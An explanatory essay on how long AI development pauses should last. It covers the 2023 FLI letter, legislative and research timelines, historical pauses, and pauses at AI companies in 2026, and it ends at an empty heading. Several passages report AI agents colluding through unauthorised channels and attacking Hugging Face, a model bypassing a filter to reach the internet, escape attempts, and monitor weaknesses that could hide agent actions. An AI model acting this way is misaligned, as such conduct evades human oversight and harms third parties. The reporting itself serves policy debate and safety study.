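# Beyond a Six-Month AI Pause: How Long Restrictions Should Last and What a Reasoned Public Debate Requires

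## What was the six-month pause, and why did its length become an issue?

The six-month pause was the central demand of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking artificial intelligence companies and research groups to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk of Tesla and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No laboratory stopped because of the letter, but the length of the pause still became an issue, partly because the Institute had proposed a programme of work for those six months that it admitted would take longer.

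### What the Institute asked for

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after the San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatures on 29 March; the Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810. The early counts call for some caution because, according to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared on 31 March, the text reached social media before its embargo ended and some people maliciously added false names. Institute staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign.

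The Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, and to keep up the pause for "at least 6 months". Labs could still sell and refine their existing systems, and AI research in general could continue. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the Institute wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium", which is a pause backed by the authority of a government or a profession.

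Kahn pointed out that the text neither defined "powerful" nor gave a method of verification. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute offered a partial definition. It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it named no figure. On verification, the institute added little in its FAQs beyond the wish that someone keep track of large pools of computing power.

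### Training, thresholds and alignment

GPT-4 was a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers make such a model by feeding text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and having it predict each next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months. The developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

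Nobody programs the resulting abilities one by one. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the Institute's president, stressed this in a podcast recorded hours before the letter came out. According to *Summary the case for halting AI development*, he argued that a task as simple as predicting the next word produces surprisingly complex and general behaviour. Developers therefore learn much of what a model can do only after they have trained it, which is a reason to restrict training as well as sales. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, traces the extreme dangers to "scaling", which means building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most applied AI research, such as cancer detection, falls outside that definition.

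A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every adjustable number in the model and every word fragment in the text. A model with 100 billion such numbers and 2 trillion fragments of text would need

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

A regulator can apply a limit of this sort before a run begins, when there is no finished model to test. But the proxy becomes less accurate over time. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that developers would eventually match GPT-4 with vastly less hardware, and he cited the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as proof that this is physically possible. If he is right, a fixed threshold on the number of operations will let more capable models through as methods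 improve.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. This is difficult because developers can reward only the behaviour they observe in training, and a system may behave well under observation for reasons other than those they intended.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Tegmark told Albergotti that once machines do AI research better than people, one should expect enormous further improvements very quickly. A six-month pause could therefore hold back very different amounts of progress, depending on whether people or such machines would have done the research.

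### The work planned for the pause

The Institute had two kinds of work in mind. The first was for laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that followed them was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A handful of companies and the specialists they call in could do this work without legislation, so a first draft within six months is at least imaginable. Meeting the standard of proof is harder. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote when the six months were over that nobody had found a way to guarantee ethical behaviour from language models.

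New public institutions were the larger undertaking. Developers were to help policymakers "dramatically accelerate" work on governance, and the Future of Life Institute listed what this should include at a minimum:

- regulatory authorities that deal only with AI
- oversight of highly capable systems, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and records of provenance, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
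- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions with the resources to handle economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

An agency needs a statute, a budget and staff, and liability rules need legislation or a series of court decisions. The Future of Life Institute used the word "accelerate" and never promised that any of this would be finished by September. In its FAQs, it conceded that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that the pause would at least channel political will. On 12 April it published a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), with seven recommendations to governments, including mandatory third-party audits and regulated access to computing power. One reader, in the forum post *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, largely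 approved of the recommendations but still judged them "far from shovel-ready policy proposals".

In the FAQs, the Institute also defended the choice of six months, saying it was too short for other countries to catch up. That brevity made the pause tolerable to people who feared competitors, but it also made the pause too short for the institutions on the list. The words "at least" allowed an extension, but the letter has no rule on who should grant one or by what test. The Institute also wrote that powerful systems should go ahead "only once we are confident" that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable, which, taken strictly, is a condition with no date attached.

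### What happened instead

People objected that six months was too short as soon as the first news reports appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, declined to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that the moratorium would be "better than no moratorium" but faulted the letter for understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it". Other critics thought a pause in 2023 was premature, or disagreed with the letter's choice of which dangers to focus on.

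The laboratories carried on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was correcting the Institute's claim, in an earlier draft of the letter, that OpenAI was training GPT-5, so his statement hardly counts as compliance. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the matter "sort of a collective action problem", in which a developer that stops alone loses ground to those that continue. Musk said in June that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023).

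By 30 May the organisers saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", they wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023). In the same document, the Institute already proposed measures with no planned end: international agreements modelled on the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, audits before large training runs, and a licensing system that would require developers to prove a powerful model was fit for release. The last item on its list was still a pause on systems well beyond the current state of the art.

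The Future of Life Institute treated 22 September 2023 as the pause's expiry date, although no pause had begun. It wrote in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. The statement it published the day before the expiry date, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), gave no second date. The Institute called for registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences conditional on proof of safety. Marcus, in his contribution, complained that "no new laws have passed".

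Six months later, governments had done more. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, listed an American executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) still found the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned". The EU AI Act, the only statute he named, was already in draft before the letter appeared, so it is weak evidence of how fast a government can legislate from scratch.

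"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023. He said his key goal had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, when people feared being called Luddites, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed as a sign of success. He had sounded different in March. He told the *Boston Globe*, "We're trying to pause development", according to MIT News, and in the podcast he presented a coordinated global pause as the only chance to bring about the necessary changes. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have tried for a pause without expecting one. But the later account dates from after the attempt had failed, and it makes the letter harder to assess as policy, because whether six months was the right length mattered much less if the aim was to start a conversation.

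### Four policies that go by the name of a pause

A fixed pause stops a defined activity until a set date. It is easy to announce and understand because nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed. But it ends on that date even if the work is unfinished. The letter's main demand was for a fixed pause, except that the length was "at least" six months.

Unlike a fixed pause, a pause with an exit condition keeps training stopped until someone shows that the condition has been met. By September 2023, Tegmark wanted a halt to more powerful models "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards", as quoted in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. The Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence takes the same form, demanding scientific consensus and public support before development goes ahead. A great deal depends on who certifies that the condition has been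 met, and a condition that nobody can certify amounts to a ban.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The Institute's letter already included the idea, quoting a passage from OpenAI about limiting how fast the computation used for new models grows. It returned in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* connects the petition with "calls for a pause", but "slowdown", the word used in the headline of CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, is more accurate.

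A permanent regulatory regime has standing rules, a body that applies them, and no planned end. Tegmark's model was the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it. Under an "FDA for AI", a company would have to wait until it could demonstrate safety, which might take a week or years, even though nobody had declared a pause. Tegmark was counting on this effect when he said that agreement on standards would "naturally cause the pause". It also explains why the same people could ask for a pause in March and licences in May without feeling they had changed their minds.

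One question is how long restrictions on frontier AI should last, and whether a date, a condition or nothing at all should end them. The other is how the public should decide. The Future of Life Institute wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but it did not explain how anyone else should make them.

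## How much can be done in six months?

Six months is enough to test a model thoroughly or to finish a modest piece of safety research. It is too short for most laws and for a typical citizens' assembly, and nobody knows how long the hardest research problems will take. AI systems also improve while this work goes on, so a late rule or recommendation will apply to more capable models than its authors had in mind.

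### Safety research

Measurement is the most predictable part of safety research. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, runs each model about 1,000 times on a set of software tasks. In theory the runs take a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because equipment fails and several people must check whether the model cheated. At that speed, one team doing one evaluation at a time could complete at most 13 to 26 in six months.

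A single study can also be quick. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that resembles people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. A group of Anthropic's Claude agents then closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

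However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Most alignment problems have no such score. Nobody can yet describe an experiment that would show that a highly capable system is safe, so there is no timetable for showing this.

### Laws and citizens' assemblies

The European Parliament's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) traces the groundwork for the EU AI Act back to 2018. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. National governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and Parliament agreed on its position in June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs to August 2028, a year later than an earlier version did.

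| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Start of enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

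Stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to come under the AI Act's rules in August 2026, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. On 19 November 2025, the Commission published its plan to postpone this date, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. So even a law meant mainly to give companies more time took eight months to take effect.

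American states can move faster. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier models, on 7 January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. Most of the duties for developers entered the bill only in July, so they went from draft to law in less than six months. But by then California had been debating the subject for well over a year. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom had vetoed it that September.

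A citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations, usually takes about a year from commission to report. Ireland's parliament approved one in July 2016 and received its report on abortion in June 2017. President Macron announced France's convention on climate in April 2019, and it reported in June 2020. Committees of the British House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK in June 2019 and received the final report in September 2020. The pandemic lengthened the French and British cases by a few months. Members meet for only a handful of weekends, and most of the remaining time is spent recruiting them, preparing the evidence and writing up the results. Climate Assembly UK first met in January 2020, so a six-month pause that began when it was commissioned would have ended before its first meeting.

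### How far the models move in the meantime

Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. METR calls this length the time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes to do it.

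If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) over *t* months, which is about 2.8 over six months, 64 over two years and 512 over three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a slower trend, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019, but reported that growth might have accelerated since 2024. The difference between the two rates matters little over six months but a great deal over three years.

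| Period | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |

All of these figures are extrapolations based on the assumption that a past trend continues. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are not long enough. Three years of four-month doublings from a 16-hour horizon would give 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. To check that forecast, researchers would have to time people on enough tasks of that length, which would take longer than the three years the forecast covers.

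Recent progress does at least fit the faster rate. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, a 180-fold increase, well above the 64-fold increase that the formula predicts. Some of this growth may be an artefact of the method. METR (2026) estimated that errors in the human task times could make the best models' horizons about 30% too high, and could not rule out 60%. Reducing the Opus 4.6 horizon by 60% would leave it at 4.8 hours, still 72 times that of Opus 3.

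A horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as useful or as dangerous. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and models do worse on messier work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. But if both horizons double every four months, that gap puts computer use about two years behind, which is less time than the EU took to agree on the AI Act.

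### Was 2023 too early?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the value of extra time depends on which models researchers can study. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with it. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so in his view, slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

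Amodei thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. "An extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, he would spend the time on alignment techniques, safety evaluations, companies' internal procedures and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He had changed his mind recently. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalled that as late as January 2026 Amodei considered it basically impossible to slow AI down. He wants to gain the time by pacing development. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

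He is largely right about research. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have observed anything like this in GPT-4. But researchers could learn more from the models of 2023 than from bacteria. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers had already studied the supervision problem that arises in Anthropic's experiment, by having a GPT-2-class model supervise GPT-4.

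The argument is weaker on institutions. A government does not need a deceptive model to hire inspectors, require companies to report accidents or find out who owns large numbers of chips. Britain announced a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 and by November had turned it into a permanent institute that tests them. That took about as long as the pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for, and no laboratory had to stop. This shows that governments could usefully begin building institutions in 2023, but they did not need a pause to do so.

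If lawmakers had started in March 2023, a law as quick as SB 53 would have taken effect in the spring of 2024. If the EU had started from nothing that same month and moved at the speed of the AI Act, its first duties for general-purpose models would have arrived in June 2027. International agreements could take much longer, since Anthropic points out that the verification regimes for earlier technologies took decades to build. These timetables are a reason to start early, and slower institutions have to start earlier.

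Amodei gives a better answer on this point in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He conceded that Congress can take several years to act, but thought that detailed rules from 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, he wrote that a company with a fixed list of requirements is very likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A law is also much harder to rewrite than a company's policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53 first and left stricter rules for later. This is a good reason to have kept early rules simple, but it hardly shows that there was nothing to do.

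It is also unclear whether a year or two would be enough today. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help. Part of the disagreement is about the goal, because greatly reducing a risk may take much less time than making it very small. Neither estimate is based on a research plan with timed steps.

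### The Collingridge dilemma

Early rules face the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are obvious, companies have invested, customers have come to rely on the product, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The EU experienced both the drawback and the advantage of legislating early. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the bill, and they had to add a whole category to cover such models. But they already had a bill to amend, while a parliament that had waited for ChatGPT would have had to start from the beginning.

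Given this dilemma, the early part of the limited time is best spent on things that will be useful whatever the technology turns out to be, such as trained staff, tests, a duty to report accidents and a legal power to set or change technical limits without a new statute. Detailed requirements can wait until there is evidence about what they should contain, but that evidence may arrive shortly before the danger does, so the preparation has to start earlier. If horizons double every four months and legislators take a year to act after a dangerous ability first appears, horizons will have grown eightfold by the time the law applies.

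A pause eases one half of the dilemma by giving governments longer to act before the next systems are in use everywhere, but researchers learn little about those systems while nobody is building them. This is the sound part of Amodei's argument about 2023, and it applies to a pause at any date. Late control is sometimes possible. Governments brought aircraft and medicines, two of Amodei's examples, under strict rules long after both were in wide use, but this took decades and many people died in the meantime.

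### Calendar time and useful time

The time a pause creates is useful only if someone assigns people to the work, pays them and allows them to do it.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and related work in recent months and that more than 100 others were to follow. In six weeks, 100 people can do work that would take one person more than 11 years.

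The same delay slows capabilities much less. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Since the delay gains so little time, whether it was worthwhile depends on what the reassigned staff get done.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tied the length of a slowdown more closely to results. It moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and the product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed such slowdowns as a first step.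 But he told Fortune (2026) that companies had to use the time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

More staff or more AI agents will speed up only some of the work. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of its code, human review became the bottleneck. Governments have more steps that are hard to speed up, and as Anthropic puts it, greater intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". A lack of permission can also delay work. Outside researchers need access to a company's models to study them, and Amodei notes that some agreements between competitors to slow down are legally difficult without government support. If the laboratories had stopped in March 2023 with these obstacles still in place, the researchers and officials meant to use the six months would have spent much of that time waiting.

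## What did earlier pauses achieve?

Earlier pauses led directly to lasting rules when someone had a defined question to answer during the pause and an authority was ready to adopt the answer. The length of the pause mattered less. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went from a halt on certain experiments to a city law in seven months, while three governments stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years and then resumed without a treaty. The AI companies' pauses of 2026 were far shorter. They improved security inside the companies but produced no rules that bind anyone else.

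### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. A bacterium that took up the combined DNA copied it every time it divided. Most of this work used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that a strain with genes from a tumour virus could escape from the laboratory and infect people.

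In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Other work could continue. Berg's group set no end date, but it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting of scientists early the following year.

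Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored the letter, but Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had complied. It helped that few laboratories had mastered the technique, and that the people who ran them knew one another and reviewed each other's papers and grant applications.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. In four days they replaced the moratorium with a scale on which riskier experiments required stricter containment. This included physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to sealed rooms, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

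The NIH turned this scale into guidelines on 23 June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal grant, but a company without federal funding could ignore them. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months, and drafting the guidelines took another sixteen, during which scientists could follow the provisional rules from Asilomar. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines several times as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than feared, and a revised version is still in force.

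The organisers of Asilomar got through their agenda in four days partly because they set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and gave no say to the people who lived near the laboratories.

### How Cambridge decided

In 1976, Harvard University was planning a laboratory for experiments at P3, the third of the NIH's four levels of containment. Some of its biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The building was old and had ants that nobody had managed to get rid of, which raised doubts about whether it could contain bacteria. A local newspaper took up the story in June, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing, which took place on the day the NIH issued its guidelines.

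Vellucci wanted to stop the research for two years. On 7 July the city council settled on a three-month moratorium that covered only experiments at P3 and at P4, the strictest level. It later extended the moratorium so that a review could finish. Harvard and its neighbour MIT could continue lower-risk work during the moratorium. The council relied on the two universities' good faith, and they complied.

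The city manager appointed eight residents to carry out the review, and the group became the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who sold heating oil, chaired it. The other members were a nun who worked at a hospital, a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer, a community activist, a former city councillor and Sheldon Krimsky, an environmental policy scholar at Tufts University who later wrote a history of the controversy. None of them did research with recombinant DNA.

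The members had to advise only on whether P3 experiments under the NIH guidelines would endanger public health in Cambridge, and could leave the ethics of genetic engineering to others. From late August they typically met twice a week, and they put in more than 100 hours altogether. They heard scientists from both sides and visited laboratories. At one long session they sat like a jury while supporters and opponents of the research argued before them.

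In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the experiments go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further conditions:

- a safety manual, and training for everyone who worked in the laboratory
- weakened bacteria for all P3 experiments
- tests of the bacteria for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics
- checks on whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers
- a community representative on each institution's safety committee
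- a city committee to oversee the research

The board also asked for federal legislation so that the same rules would cover private companies. In its report, it wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

The council ended the moratorium on 7 February 1977 with an ordinance that closely followed the board's advice. The ordinance applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it, and banned P4 experiments. It was the first American law on such research, and Cambridge still has a biosafety committee.

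The board needed only about four months, much less than the citizens' assemblies in Ireland, France and Britain. The city manager had picked its eight members, which is quicker than drawing a large group by lot but gives them a weaker claim to represent the city. The board also had the NIH guidelines to work from. Its additions were modest enough that a sceptic could say it merely approved what the scientists had written, but they were specific and came from people who had begun with little knowledge of the subject. City officials have since credited the early law with attracting biotechnology companies because it made the rules clear to them. This is hard to prove, as Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of these companies anyway.

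### Nuclear tests

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded about 300 nuclear weapons, and parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk. The Soviet government announced in March that it would stop testing. In August the Americans and the British offered to suspend their own tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

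The only way to enforce this moratorium was to threaten to resume testing. When the year ran out, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to test again but would give notice before it did. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The other three nuclear powers did not test until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed. American tests followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union had prepared well, and by the end of October it had set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

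The negotiators in Geneva had spent the time on verification. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect most tests. New American data soon showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The United States therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than Moscow would accept, and the two sides never resolved the disagreement.

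The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. It avoided the verification problem by leaving out underground tests, and it is still in force. How much the moratorium contributed to the treaty is uncertain. The negotiators had learned during its three years what they could and could not verify, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given their leaders a much stronger reason to agree. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force.

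### Viruses and embryos

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the term usually refers to experiments that make a virus more dangerous or more contagious. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin adapted the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause lasted about a year because governments needed far longer than 60 days to review their rules.

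The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH identified about 20 affected projects and later exempted roughly half of them.

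The government had also assigned a federal advisory board on biosecurity to recommend a policy, with the help of a commissioned study of risks and benefits and two public meetings at the National Academies. The board reported in May 2016, after 19 months. Officials took another 19 months to turn its advice into a procedure for reviewing funding proposals. They adopted the procedure on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

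That procedure settled little. Officials reviewed only a handful of projects, mostly out of public view, and critics complained that the definitions let risky work through. The government published a broader replacement in 2024. In May 2025, before the replacement took effect, President Trump ordered a new policy and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was in place. This new pause followed an earlier one of 38 months and seven years of rules.

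Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that children can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. In response, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* in March 2019 for a moratorium of fixed length, and suggested five years. During that time no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but laboratory research could continue. Afterwards a country could allow such pregnancies if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad agreement in its own society.

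No international body adopted the proposed five-year pause, which would have ended in March 2024. An international commission and a World Health Organization committee worked on standards instead. In May 2025, three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. National law has done more in practice. Dozens of countries already prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, and China added the offence to its criminal code. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to attempt them. The ban is a clause in the annual budget that Congress has to renew, and it has already lasted longer than the proposed five years.

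### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the first of OpenAI's pauses. The attack began during ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

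A second reason for the delay was early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

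OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach, staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

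OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. The company also reported that in a test modelled on the July attack, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the pause helped, since OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of research.

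A better test of the summer's work came on 20 September, when a model in training bypassed a filter and asked an outside chatbot a question while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The automatic stop that staff were counting on had failed. Detection had worked, but OpenAI missed its own 30-minute standard by a wide margin.

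OpenAI paused again, and this time it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. With code and hints from the researchers, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI closed these routes and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October.

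The September pause has ended, and OpenAI decided when. Outsiders have seen some of the evidence. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

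### Anthropic's delay and the problem of checking it

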